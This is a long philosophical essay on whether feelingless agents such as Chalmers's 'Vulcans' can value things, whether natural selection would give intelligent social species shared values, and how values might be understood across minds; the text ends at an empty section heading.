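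Helm argues that it makes no sense to say someone cares about a thing if she wouldn't respond emotionally whatever happened to it. This is plausible for people with ordinary emotions, because a complete lack of response would need explaining. It is less convincing for someone who has no emotions, since that already explains her lack of response.

A stronger case for Helm's view is his example of Martin, an executive devoted to his career. Martin recognises that he and his children are missing something, but he feels no great loss. He has tried to spend more time at home and found it a chore, so he resolves to come to care about his family's interests. If valuing his family only meant judging them important and making time for them, he could keep to a stricter timetable. He seems to want something more, and part of it is emotional.

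But Martin finds family life a chore and takes pride in his work, and both feelings make this harder. An agent without feelings would have neither obstacle. The example therefore supports the claim that human caring normally includes emotion, but it doesn't show that an agent without feelings couldn't value anything.

So far, the disagreement may be partly about which attitude to call "valuing". Scheffler could agree that the campaigner is committed to the marsh, and Bratman could agree that most people who value a marsh would grieve for it. But definitions can't settle whether the campaigner has any reason to do what she does.

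### Vulcans and their predecessors

Several philosophers have imagined beings who lack some or all affect. Galen Strawson's Aldebaranians, in *Mental Reality* (1994), have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. They also have states that combine with their information about the world to produce apparently goal-directed behaviour. Strawson used them to examine whether desire requires affect. In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers described Phenumb, who feels pain but is neither pleased when he gets what he wants nor disappointed when he fails, because he has no feelings connected with his desires. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* discusses David DeGrazia's more recent example of conscious but unfeeling angels who do certain things simply because it is right to do them.

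Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans resemble the Aldebaranians, but he says more about the Vulcans' goals. They wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment or show anger or joy. They might still want to advance science, help those around them or look after their own interests. They judge these goals important, and this judgement moves them to act.

Vulcans would be impossible if every conscious state involved some affect. But Chalmers argues that many perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states. Shepherd thinks that feelings such as curiosity and mental effort are present throughout human thought, but he doubts that all thinking must involve them.

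It is also unclear whether a judgement could move a being with no affect at all. Chalmers points out that people do many mundane things without any affect. But a man who locks his back door without feeling anything would probably be upset if someone burgled his house, so his action still serves an end he has feelings about. Chalmers also cites the research on wanting and liking, but the "wanting" it describes is mostly an urge triggered by cues, such as a rat's urge to press a lever for sugar, which isn't a judgement that sugar is important.

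This evidence therefore doesn't show that value judgements alone have ever moved anyone to act. If Roskies is right about the patients she discusses, such judgements can fail to motivate people. But Chalmers needs only the possibility of an agent built so that its judgements control its actions, and that seems coherent.

Chalmers describes the Vulcans' motives using Melinda Vadas's 1984 distinction between affective and non-affective desires. A person has an affective desire when she wants a good meal because she will enjoy it, and a non-affective one when she wants to advance science because she judges it important. He thinks Vulcans have only non-affective desires, and that these matter morally about as much as affective ones.

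### Radioman

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that Vulcans have no desires, because motivation without feeling gives an agent no reason to act. His example is Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on any radio that is off but has no interest in music or news. Radioman isn't acting by reflex, since he wouldn't press a button he believed was wired to explosives.

The argument goes as follows:

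- If someone wants a thing for its own sake, she has some reason to pursue it.
- Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, even when it would cost him nothing.
- So he doesn't want radios to be on for its own sake. He doesn't want it as a means to anything else either.
- But he is disposed to do whatever he believes will turn them on, so being disposed to bring something about isn't enough for wanting it.

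The reasons that desires provide can be weak or misleading. For example, a woman who wants gin and doesn't know that her glass contains petrol has some reason to drink it.

Smithies thinks Radioman lacks any disposition to feel a desire for radios to be on. He thinks this feeling presents its object as attractive, rather than being a bare sensation or urge, and so gives a person a reason to pursue the object. On this affective account of how desires justify action, someone who feels like doing a handstand has a reason to do one, even if she doesn't believe that handstands are worthwhile.

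In this argument, Smithies sets aside whether such feelings are always forms of pleasure or displeasure. Hunger and unrequited love suggest that they aren't forms of pleasure, since both can feel bad while presenting their objects as attractive. Elsewhere he defends a hedonic account, on which desires provide reasons by disposing people to feel pleasure at the thought of what they want. On this account, a rejected lover enjoys imagining that his love is returned and suffers because he knows it isn't, but he isn't necessarily seeking pleasure for himself.

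Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do so, though not an especially good one. His more important reply is that Vulcans aren't much like Radioman, who turns on radios without thinking that it achieves anything important. A Vulcan chemist repeats an experiment because she judges that it will advance science and that science is important.

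Quinn thought that a person has a reason to follow an inclination only if she believes it leads to something good, and that Radioman lacks this belief. But Radioman also feels no attraction to his goal, so his case doesn't show whether he needs the feeling or the belief.

### The regress argument

One of Smithies's two arguments against Quinn's answer is that people can have reasons without believing that what they are doing is good. In an example he takes from Nomy Arpaly, Huckleberry Finn acts rationally when he helps Jim escape from slavery, even though he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Children and animals can also act rationally on their desires without making value judgements. This shows that value judgements aren't necessary for having reasons, but Vulcans can still have reasons as long as value judgements are sufficient.

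Smithies also argues that value judgements aren't sufficient to give someone reasons to act. Suppose Radioman comes to believe, for no reason, that it is valuable for radios to be on. This belief doesn't give him a reason to turn them on. If he had good grounds for it, the reason would come from those grounds by way of the belief. Smithies concludes that value judgements can't be the original source of reasons, but that a feeling of desire can, because someone can feel attracted to a thing for its own sake, without any further reason.

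Chalmers replies that the same argument would apply to any justified belief, including beliefs about mathematics. Some philosophers end such a regress by holding that certain beliefs need no support from other beliefs, or that intuitions justify them. Others hold that beliefs can justify each other by fitting together. A Vulcan's belief that knowledge is worth having could be justified in any of these ways, and Chalmers sees no reason to think value judgements are harder to justify than mathematical ones.

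This seems to answer the regress argument, which shows that reasons need a source but not that the source must be a feeling. Smithies could compare felt desire with perception. Seeing a cup gives someone a reason to believe it is there, and she doesn't need grounds for seeing it. But Chalmers could say the same about an intuition that knowledge is valuable.

A defender of Smithies might then argue that intuitions about value are affective. People who say that cruelty seems wrong often feel some revulsion at it, and without that feeling it might not seem wrong to them. If intuitions about value always depend on feeling in this way, a Vulcan can't have the intuitions that would justify her judgements. Some reasoning about value appears to need less feeling. For example, someone can conclude that two equally severe pains matter equally because she finds no relevant difference between them. But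 she is assuming that pain matters, which many people would say they learned by feeling it.

Even if a value judgement only passes on a reason that already exists, the agent still has that reason. Suppose a Vulcan digs a well because villagers are suffering from thirst. If their suffering is a reason to help them, her judgement doesn't have to create that reason. Smithies says his premise about desires is compatible with the Kantian view that morality gives people reasons that needn't align with what they want. If that view is right, a Vulcan could have good reasons to help others without any desires in his sense. She might still lack more personal reasons, such as a reason to collect stamps rather than coins.

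### Desire as learning

Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that desire is essentially connected with reward, rather than with the action and pleasure it normally leads to. On his theory, wanting something for its own sake means that representing it as having happened tends to produce a learning signal. If a woman wants her team to win, news of a victory contributes to a signal that strengthens the patterns of brain activity that led up to it. In humans, dopamine carries this signal, which doesn't have to feel like anything.

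The three kinds of theory treat Radioman and a Vulcan scientist differently.

| Theory of desire | Does Radioman want radios to be on? | Does the Vulcan want to advance science? |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Yes, because he is disposed to turn them on. | Yes, because she is disposed to advance it. |
| Affective | No, because he feels no attraction to it. | No, because she feels no attraction to it. |
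| Reward-based | Only if a radio's coming on helps to produce a learning signal in him. | Only if scientific progress helps to produce one in her. |

On Schroeder's theory, a Vulcan who judged science important and spent her life on it still wouldn't want science to advance for its own sake if news of a discovery never produced a learning signal in her. This is a strange consequence, but Schroeder can reply that the underlying nature of desire, like that of water, may differ from what common sense suggests. Even so, if an agent stopped learning altogether but pursued the same things as before, it would be odd to say that it no longer wanted them.

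The theory also leaves Smithies's question about reasons unanswered. If the click of a radio reinforced Radioman's behaviour, then by Schroeder's definition he would want radios to be on, but turning them on would still seem pointless. So having a reason to act might require feeling even if desire doesn't.

### Desire and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Smithies connects moral status with desire through Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone must have some connection with what that person would find attractive. Smithies infers that nothing can be good or bad for a being that doesn't want anything for its own sake. Since he thinks Vulcans have no desires, he concludes that they have no welfare and therefore no moral status. DeGrazia reaches a similar conclusion about his angels, because they don't care emotionally whether they achieve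 their aims.

Chalmers finds this hard to accept because he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, even though rainforests matter only because of their effects on other beings. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human even if it affected nobody else.

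Chalmers also asks us to imagine people with extremely faint feelings. If they matter morally as much as anyone else, it seems strange that losing the last trace of feeling would make them stop mattering. Smithies could reply that a faint desire is still a desire, so these people meet his condition and Vulcans don't. A small difference in feeling could then make a large moral difference, but only if he is right that desire requires feeling.

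The philosopher Luke Roelofs proposes as a compromise that moral status depends on having conscious states that motivate a being by giving it reasons to act. These states might include value judgements as well as feelings. If they do, Vulcans have moral status, but a conscious being that nothing could motivate would still lack it.

Shepherd asks why these states have to be conscious. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that functions like a human but has no conscious experience. A Vulcan's zombie counterpart would make the same plans, pursue the same goals, and seem to make the same value judgements. If those are what make Vulcans matter morally, zombies should matter too.

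Smithies agrees that the action-based theory gives desires to zombies if it gives them to Vulcans. He takes this as a reason to reject the theory and deny that either has desires. Shepherd is tempted to conclude instead that both deserve moral consideration. Chalmers thinks non-affective desires are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but he is unsure about zombies. He suggests that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. He also thinks AI systems might become conscious before they have any affect, in which case people would have to decide how to treat something like a real Vulcan.

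### The disputed premise

Chalmers and Smithies disagree about whether judging that something is worth pursuing can give an agent a reason to pursue it when no feeling supports the judgement. Without resolving this disagreement, they could agree that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, that Vulcans would work hard for science, and even that nothing is good for a being without desires.

If value judgements can be justified without feeling, the Vulcan scientist and the campaigner may value what they work for, though they lack the emotions that usually go with valuing. If they can't, the scientist has no more reason of her own to advance science than Radioman has to turn on radios. Smithies's regress argument doesn't settle this, because it assumes that value judgements can't be justified without feeling.

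## Whether natural selection gives social species the same values

Most people value their own child's life more than a stranger's, and few came to do so by reasoning. Mammals that neglected their young left few descendants, so the tendency to value one's children is probably inherited. If other social species faced the same problems as our ancestors, natural selection might have given them the same values, and intelligent creatures on another planet might care about much the same things as humans. Biologists have worked out some of the conditions under which selection favours cooperation, and these give reasons both for and against expecting shared values.

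### Helping relatives

A gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule. Selection favours helping when

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient shares a given gene with the helper through recent common descent. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

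Suppose an animal can give a warning call that reduces its own expected offspring by one and increases the listener's by three. If the listener is a full sibling, relatedness times benefit (rb) is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the caller loses, so a gene for calling spreads. If the listener is a first cousin, rb is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene dies out. A single cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread. But if three cousins hear the same call and each gains three offspring, rb totals 1.125, so selection favours calling.

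The rule should apply wherever creatures inherit traits and can direct help to their relatives, whether or not they are mammals or live on Earth. It is therefore reasonable to guess that any social species that evolved favours its kin to some degree.

### Helping in return

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other, but each can gain more by accepting help and giving none. Game theorists represent this situation with the prisoner's dilemma. These are typical payoffs for one player:

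| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single meeting, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. A player who always cooperates with such a partner can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − w). One who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating pays at least as well if

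3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w,

which means that w must be at least 0.5. If w is 0.9, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. If the players will probably never meet again and w is 0.2, cooperation earns 3.75 and defection 5.25.

A more forgiving strategy needs a longer relationship to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the 1980s, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only if w is at least two thirds. So a species that holds grudges and one that forgives could both cooperate, but the forgiving one would need longer relationships.

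The calculation shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will arise. In a population where everyone defects, a lone cooperator gets 0 in the first round and does worse than its neighbours. Still, reciprocity seems to have evolved in animals quite unlike us. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for roost-mates that failed to feed, and Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported in 2013 that the amount a bat had received from another was a better predictor of how much it gave that bat than relatedness was.

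### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin wrote that he thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. In his account, a hungry animal might snatch food from a companion. Hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall vividly, but the social instinct is always present. When the animal later remembers what it did, it feels dissatisfied or even miserable, because a lasting instinct gave way to a brief one. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them.

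Darwin expected intelligent social animals to have a conscience without agreeing about what was right. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. In a later edition he answered two critics. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had done so by killing infant girls. Frances Power Cobbe objected that this would reverse the principles of social duty, and he replied that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community.

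Hamilton's rule is enough to explain why worker bees drive the males, or drones, out of the hive in autumn. By then a drone has almost no chance of mating, so feeding him brings almost no benefit and uses honey the colony needs for winter.

Relatedness also works differently in bees. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have a single set of genes, which they pass on whole to every daughter. Workers with the same father are therefore related to each other by 0.75, but to their brothers by only 0.25. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs that become males. Her full sister is related to those males by 0.375 and her half-sister by 0.125. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal shares of the workers, the average worker's relatedness to another worker's son is

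1/8 + 1/(4n).

If a honeybee queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, so workers should prefer their nephews to their brothers. With two fathers it is 0.25, the same as her relatedness to her brothers, so she should be indifferent. Queens usually mate with a dozen or more males, which lowers it to about 0.15. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that honeybee workers destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay, while sparing the queen's. If bees had moral views, whether they thought it right to destroy a sister's egg might depend on how many males their mother had mated with.

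### When killing pays

The food supply can also change the result. Suppose two booby chicks, full siblings, share a nest in a bad year. If both stay, each has a 30% chance of surviving. If the elder kills the younger, its own chance rises to 80%, a gain of 0.5. The younger loses its 0.3 chance, which counts half because they are full siblings, so the weighted loss is 0.15 and selection favours killing. In a good year, each might have an 80% chance if both stay, and the elder might have 85% alone. Killing would then raise the elder's chance by only 0.05, with a weighted loss of 0.4, so selection would oppose it. These numbers are invented, but elder blue-footed booby chicks are more likely to kill the younger when food is short. In the related Nazca booby, the first chick almost always pushes the second out of the nest within days.

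Highly cooperative animals also kill infants. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Subordinate female meerkats babysit and sometimes suckle the dominant female's pups, but she may kill theirs. It also matters how dependent the young are. If a species laid a thousand eggs at a time and most of the young had to die, its members could hardly treat every death as a tragedy and still do the other things they needed to do.

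Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, and no animal has to care about the value of rb − c. So even if bees, boobies and humans all follow the rule in different circumstances, they need not share the same values, as a doctor with one dose of a drug and a doctor with plenty can. A starving human who pushed a brother out of a lifeboat might feel guilty for the rest of his life, but a booby chick that could reflect on what it had done would not necessarily regret it.

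In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse and the ant expert Edward O. Wilson drew the stronger conclusion that the ethical code of one species cannot be translated into that of another. They held that genes bias how minds develop, making people learn some things easily and resist others. For example, children who grow up together in their first six years or so are rarely attracted to each other as adults, and this held even for unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim. The bias probably evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy offspring, and many cultures reinforce it with a formal taboo. They argued that another intelligent species would have other biases, and its members might feel certain that cannibalism, incest or killing one's parents was right.

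Ruse and Wilson's examples support the claim that moral codes can differ in content, but their conclusion about translation is too strong. A species that ate its dead might do so to honour them, and humans could understand that without wanting to join in. Ruse and Wilson also use kin selection and reciprocity to explain human morality, and both could operate in the other species, which might approve of cannibalism and still condemn anyone who failed to return a favour.

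### Species on other planets

Ruse (1985), in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, considered whether extraterrestrials would share our values, with a title that refers to an act most people consider indisputably wrong. If moral rules depend on a species' evolved nature, as Ruse and Wilson argue, the answer depends on facts about the Andromedans, such as whether they choose their mates and how being forced affects them. In a species that reproduced by releasing eggs and sperm into the sea, the act might not exist. In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, Ruse accepts that Darwinism implies "an essential relativism about morality".

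A moral realist could agree with much of this. If forcing a mate is wrong because it injures and terrifies someone who refuses, it would also be wrong on Andromeda wherever it had those effects. The realist and Ruse would disagree about a species whose members suffered from the act as humans do but had evolved to think it proper. Ruse's relativism implies that the members of this species would not have missed any moral fact.

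In the same collection, the AI researcher Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that we should expect intelligent aliens to think like us. He reasoned that because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, an intelligent creature has to divide the world into objects, look for causes, break problems into subgoals and decide how to spend its time. He thought aliens would do the same because these abilities evolve easily and no alternatives do.

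Minsky supported this with an experiment on very simple computing machines. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the possible sets of rules for them, starting with the smallest, and watched what the first few thousand did. Most stopped, erased their input or looped. All those that did anything interesting repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a form of counting. Minsky inferred that any search through simple processes will find arithmetic early, and will find nothing else like it until the processes become far more complicated. This lack of close alternatives is also why nobody can remove the number 4 and keep the rest of arithmetic working. If 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and working through the other consequences only renames the numbers.

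Reciprocity may be another idea of this kind. Tit-for-tat can be written in one line, and a creature that had to trade with others would probably find it or something close to it. Minsky suggests that simple ideas about utility and trade might be nearly universal. But a strategy for exchange doesn't determine what the parties want from it, so two species could both return favours even if one valued sunlight and the other darkness.

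Minsky's argument therefore supports shared ways of thinking far better than shared final goals. Every intelligence might need the concept of a goal, but we can infer little from that about which goals it will have. He calls his arguments very weak and limits them to minds still occupied with survival and control of their surroundings. He concedes that we might be unable to sympathise with what more advanced aliens find important.

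### The human record

Anthropologists can at least check whether human societies agree. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Kin selection and reciprocity deal with two of these problems. Others include coordinating a group and settling disputes without a fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs from the ethnographic records of 60 societies, from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states, to see whether people considered each behaviour good or bad.

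| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people approve of it |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 (90%) |
| Helping family | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 (15%) |

Of the 962 judgements in the records, 961 were favourable. In the one exception, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone, though seven other paragraphs described them respecting property. The low figures mostly reflect gaps in the records, since societies covered by more paragraphs tended to show more of the seven values.

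The method probably exaggerates this near-unanimity. Coders had instructions to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and an ethnographer is unlikely to write "family loyalty" about something people despise. The study also recorded only whether a society held each value, not how it ranked them. Curry and colleagues had the impression that rankings differed, with some societies putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. Two societies with the same values could then disagree about whether a man whose brother committed murder should hand him over to the village.

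In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to search the records of 256 societies for vocabulary connected with the same seven values. They found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with small differences depending on where people lived and how they got their food. Their results agreed with the earlier coding by hand. Counting words allows a much larger sample but is a cruder test of what people approve of.

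In a comment on the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked why people regard cooperation as a duty when they might simply like it, as they like ice cream. He pointed out that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. He also doubted that cooperation covers all of morality, since people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and someone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig isn't objecting to a failure to cooperate.

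Even perfect agreement among humans would not show that selection leads different species to the same values. All human societies descend from the same ancestors and inherited much the same brain. They might agree because of this shared inheritance, just as people everywhere have five fingers, which doesn't tell us how many fingers intelligent aliens would have. Ruse and Wilson expect human cultures to agree for this reason, but expect other intelligent species to differ. Convergence occurs when separate lineages evolve the same feature independently, as octopuses and vertebrates did with camera-like eyes. Biologists need to look at other animals to find convergent values.

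### Monkeys, cucumbers and grapes

The best-known candidate for a shared value is a dislike of unfair treatment. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained five capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for a piece of cucumber. When a monkey saw its neighbour get a grape for the same token, it often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber, and some threw it at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys objected to getting less than another monkey.

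But a monkey might reject cucumber just because it has seen a grape and hoped for one. To separate these explanations, researchers show an animal the better food without giving it to anyone, or put the food in an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations.

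| Comparison | Odds of refusing, relative to the comparison condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A partner got a better deal | 1.3 times | 0.97 to 1.7 |
| Better food was on show, whoever got it | 1.7 times | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A partner got a better deal, compared with better food merely on show | 1.0 times | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the fairness explanation. Once a better reward was in view, giving it to a partner made no detectable difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no significant effect of unfairness in capuchins alone or in chimpanzees alone. But studies using similar procedures with people find that comparison with others matters. Children as young as four give up rewards to avoid getting less than someone else in every culture researchers have tested.

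The intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect. The analysis covered only tasks in which animals accept or refuse a reward, and it could have missed a real effect in one species. A newer study, *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025), reports an aversion to unequal rewards in bonobos. But bonobos and chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, so a shared dislike of unfairness could have come from a common ancestor. The same aversion in ravens or parrots would be better evidence of convergence, but the combined data give little support for it in those birds.

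### What could be shared

Two species that behave alike might not value the same things. They could share a behaviour, the feelings that produce it, or what they value for its own sake, without sharing the other two. Selection acts on what animals do, because that affects how many descendants they leave. It can favour a feeling only through the feeling's effects, and a different feeling might have the same effects.

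In a 2011 experiment on rescue, for example, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Over several days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube's door and free the cagemate, while only 5 of 40 learned to open it when the tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats usually opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for the cagemate.

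Ants rescue each other too. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied ants down with nylon thread and partly covered them with sand. Other ants dug away the sand and bit at the thread when the trapped ant was from their own colony, but not when it was from another. Hamilton's rule explains why such behaviour can evolve in ants, and it doesn't require them to feel distress, or anything else, when a nestmate is trapped.

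Something like distress seems to play a part in whether rats help each other. Bartal and colleagues reported in 2016 that rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing companions trapped in a tube. They still opened the tube for chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too drowsy or clumsy for the task. A rat may help because another's distress upsets it. This is evidence for functional affect, but it doesn't show whether the rat feels upset.

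It is also unclear what the rat wants. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats open the door because they want company. A rat might also want to end its own distress, or want the other rat to be free for its own sake. All of these goals would usually lead it to open the door, and as long as they did, natural selection would favor them about equally.

Darwin had already suggested that animals probably follow many instincts simply because they inherited them, without pleasure or pain prompting them. A young pointer seems unable to help pointing when it first smells game, and a caged squirrel pats nuts as if to bury them, even though it can't. He still thought that most social animals help each other because doing so satisfies them and holding back makes them miserable. But if some instincts work without feeling, one species could care for its young out of affection while another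 did so by an unfeeling routine.

Selection might still favour some inner states over others. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt make people trustworthy even when they could gain by cheating. Someone who only calculates their own advantage will cheat when they know a relationship is about to end, so others avoid them, but someone who is visibly prone to guilt can attract partners. Selection could therefore favour creatures that tend to keep agreements even when they calculate that breaking them would be better for them. Guilt produces this tendency in humans, but a fixed rule against cheating might also produce it in a creature whose inner workings others could inspect.

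The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made a similar argument about final goals in *Unto Others* (1998). They compared a parent who wants her child to be well with one who wants only to feel good. The second parent helps only if the child's trouble makes her feel bad and she believes that helping will make her feel better. If either condition fails, she doesn't help. Caring about the child directly is more reliable, so selection should favour it. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the selfish parent could be more reliable than Sober and Wilson allowed, because the belief that helping brings relief could be built in and hard to dislodge.

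If Sober and Wilson are right, social species with helpless young may converge on valuing their young for their own sake. This is perhaps the best case for a shared final goal, but it is limited to such species, and each parent would value her own offspring, so a human and an intelligent lioness would have no common aim. Valuing her young also wouldn't determine which other animals a parent helps. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that white rats raised from birth with black-hooded rats freed trapped black-hooded strangers but not white ones, so they seem to have learned from experience which rats to help.

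### Street's dilemma

If selection shaped human values and could easily have shaped them differently, we may wonder whether ours are correct. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street used this doubt to argue against realism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them. She imagines humans having evolved to be more like lions, bonobos or social insects. Men might then think that circumstances demanded killing another man's babies, or everyone might think the community's welfare far more important than their own survival.

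Street argues that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. She asks realists how the evolutionary influences on our values are related to the true values. If they are unrelated, selection could have led us to the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides carry the boat. If they are related, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who recognised true values survived better. But biologists can explain our values without supposing this. People who thought they had reason to care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children, whether or not the thought was true.

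Twenty years earlier, Ruse and Wilson argued that evolution makes objective morality redundant, because we would think about right and wrong as we do even if it didn't exist. Street's argument is stronger because it explains why realists can't just add that our moral beliefs also happen to be true.

In *Robust Ethics* (2014), the realist philosopher Erik Wielenberg replies by suggesting that the same mental capacities give a creature moral rights and lead it to believe it has them. He thinks a being that can reflect on its life and recognise limits on how others may treat it has the capacities that rights depend on. Its belief that it has rights will then tend to be true, even though the truth didn't cause the belief and natural selection didn't favour the belief for being true.

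Wielenberg also doubts that we could so easily have ended up with the values of lions. *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes his view that moral thinking grew out of an unusually long childhood. Human children need care for so many years that their parents have to stay together and other adults have to help. A species without this history might never have begun to moralise. Wielenberg thinks social insects are so unlike us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature permit a moralising version of them.

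Wielenberg's reply to the coincidence assumes that reflective beings have rights, and Street can object that this assumption is a product of the same evolutionary history. Wielenberg can answer that any defence of a human faculty has to trust some of its results. For example, we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without using it. This seems fair, but we can also check sight against touch and measurement, and it is harder to name an independent check on values.

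Hamilton's rule and the repeated prisoner's dilemma give us reason to expect some agreement between intelligent species with no shared ancestry, such as that promises bind and that children matter, even if there were no true values to discover. Finding such agreement would therefore be a weaker check on our beliefs than it might seem, although it would make them seem less accidental. Disagreement wouldn't settle the matter either, since a realist could say that one species was wrong, as Sidgwick presumably thought of Darwin's bees.

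## Whether values can be communicated between minds that feel differently

Before we could argue with one of Darwin's bees about killing her brothers, we would have to find out what she valued, and we could succeed in three ways. A man with no interest in birds who is married to a birdwatcher can predict, after a few years, that she will drive four hours to see a Siberian warbler blown off course by a storm but will ignore a pigeon across the road. He may also come to understand why the warbler seems worth the drive, since finding one takes skill and she may never get another chance, even if he would rather stay at home. If he starts looking for warblers when she is away, he has come to value them himself.

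People don't always come to predict, understand and share another person's values in the same order. A husband could predict his wife's birdwatching trips from an app that reports rare birds, without any idea why she makes them. A child may value her family's visits to a grave years before she understands them. So an agent that feels differently from us, or feels nothing, might succeed at one of these and fail at another.

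### Making sense of a want

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he says he doesn't want it for anything, people may guess that he likes the smell. If he rejects every suggestion and insists that he just wants it, Anscombe thinks they can no longer make sense of his claim. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her as saying that a man must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the mud has this good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling examines her related claim that if we keep asking someone why he wants a thing, we must eventually reach an answer that makes further questions pointless. "It's pleasant" seems to be such an answer.

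Anscombe thinks we can make sense of even very strange wants, such as Satan's in *Paradise Lost* when he says "Evil be thou my good", because he could explain that he wants to keep his will free by never submitting. Likewise, a human who has never found sulphur soothing could understand an alien who bathes in it because it soothes him.

But she understands this answer partly because other things soothe her. A philosophical Vulcan would learn from it that the alien seeks out sulphur and avoids going without it, yet she might not see why anyone would bother. She would understand better if the alien said that the bath prevented infection, since she can judge health important. She might therefore understand some human wants but only be able to predict others.

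Donald Davidson thought that we can't understand anyone without sharing many of their values. Suppose a stranger says an unknown word as she pushes away a bowl of steaming soup. The word may mean "hot", if she doesn't want to burn her mouth, or "delicious", if she avoids delicious food. To translate it, we have to make assumptions about her beliefs and her wants together. Davidson wrote in *Mental Events* (1970) that an interpreter must try to see a speaker as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. In *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), he argued that people can disagree about some values only if they agree about many others. If we interpreted a stranger as having values completely unlike ours, we would have more reason to doubt our interpretation than to believe it.

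Davidson argues convincingly that an interpreter needs some assumptions about what people want, but those wants don't have to match the interpreter's own. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that we should instead assume that people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as ours are. Someone who dislikes honey could still assume that Darwin's bees want to save it for the winter, because he knows what a hive needs. This approach works less well for interpreting a Vulcan scientist, whose main goals don't come from bodily needs.

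### Using a stranger's value words

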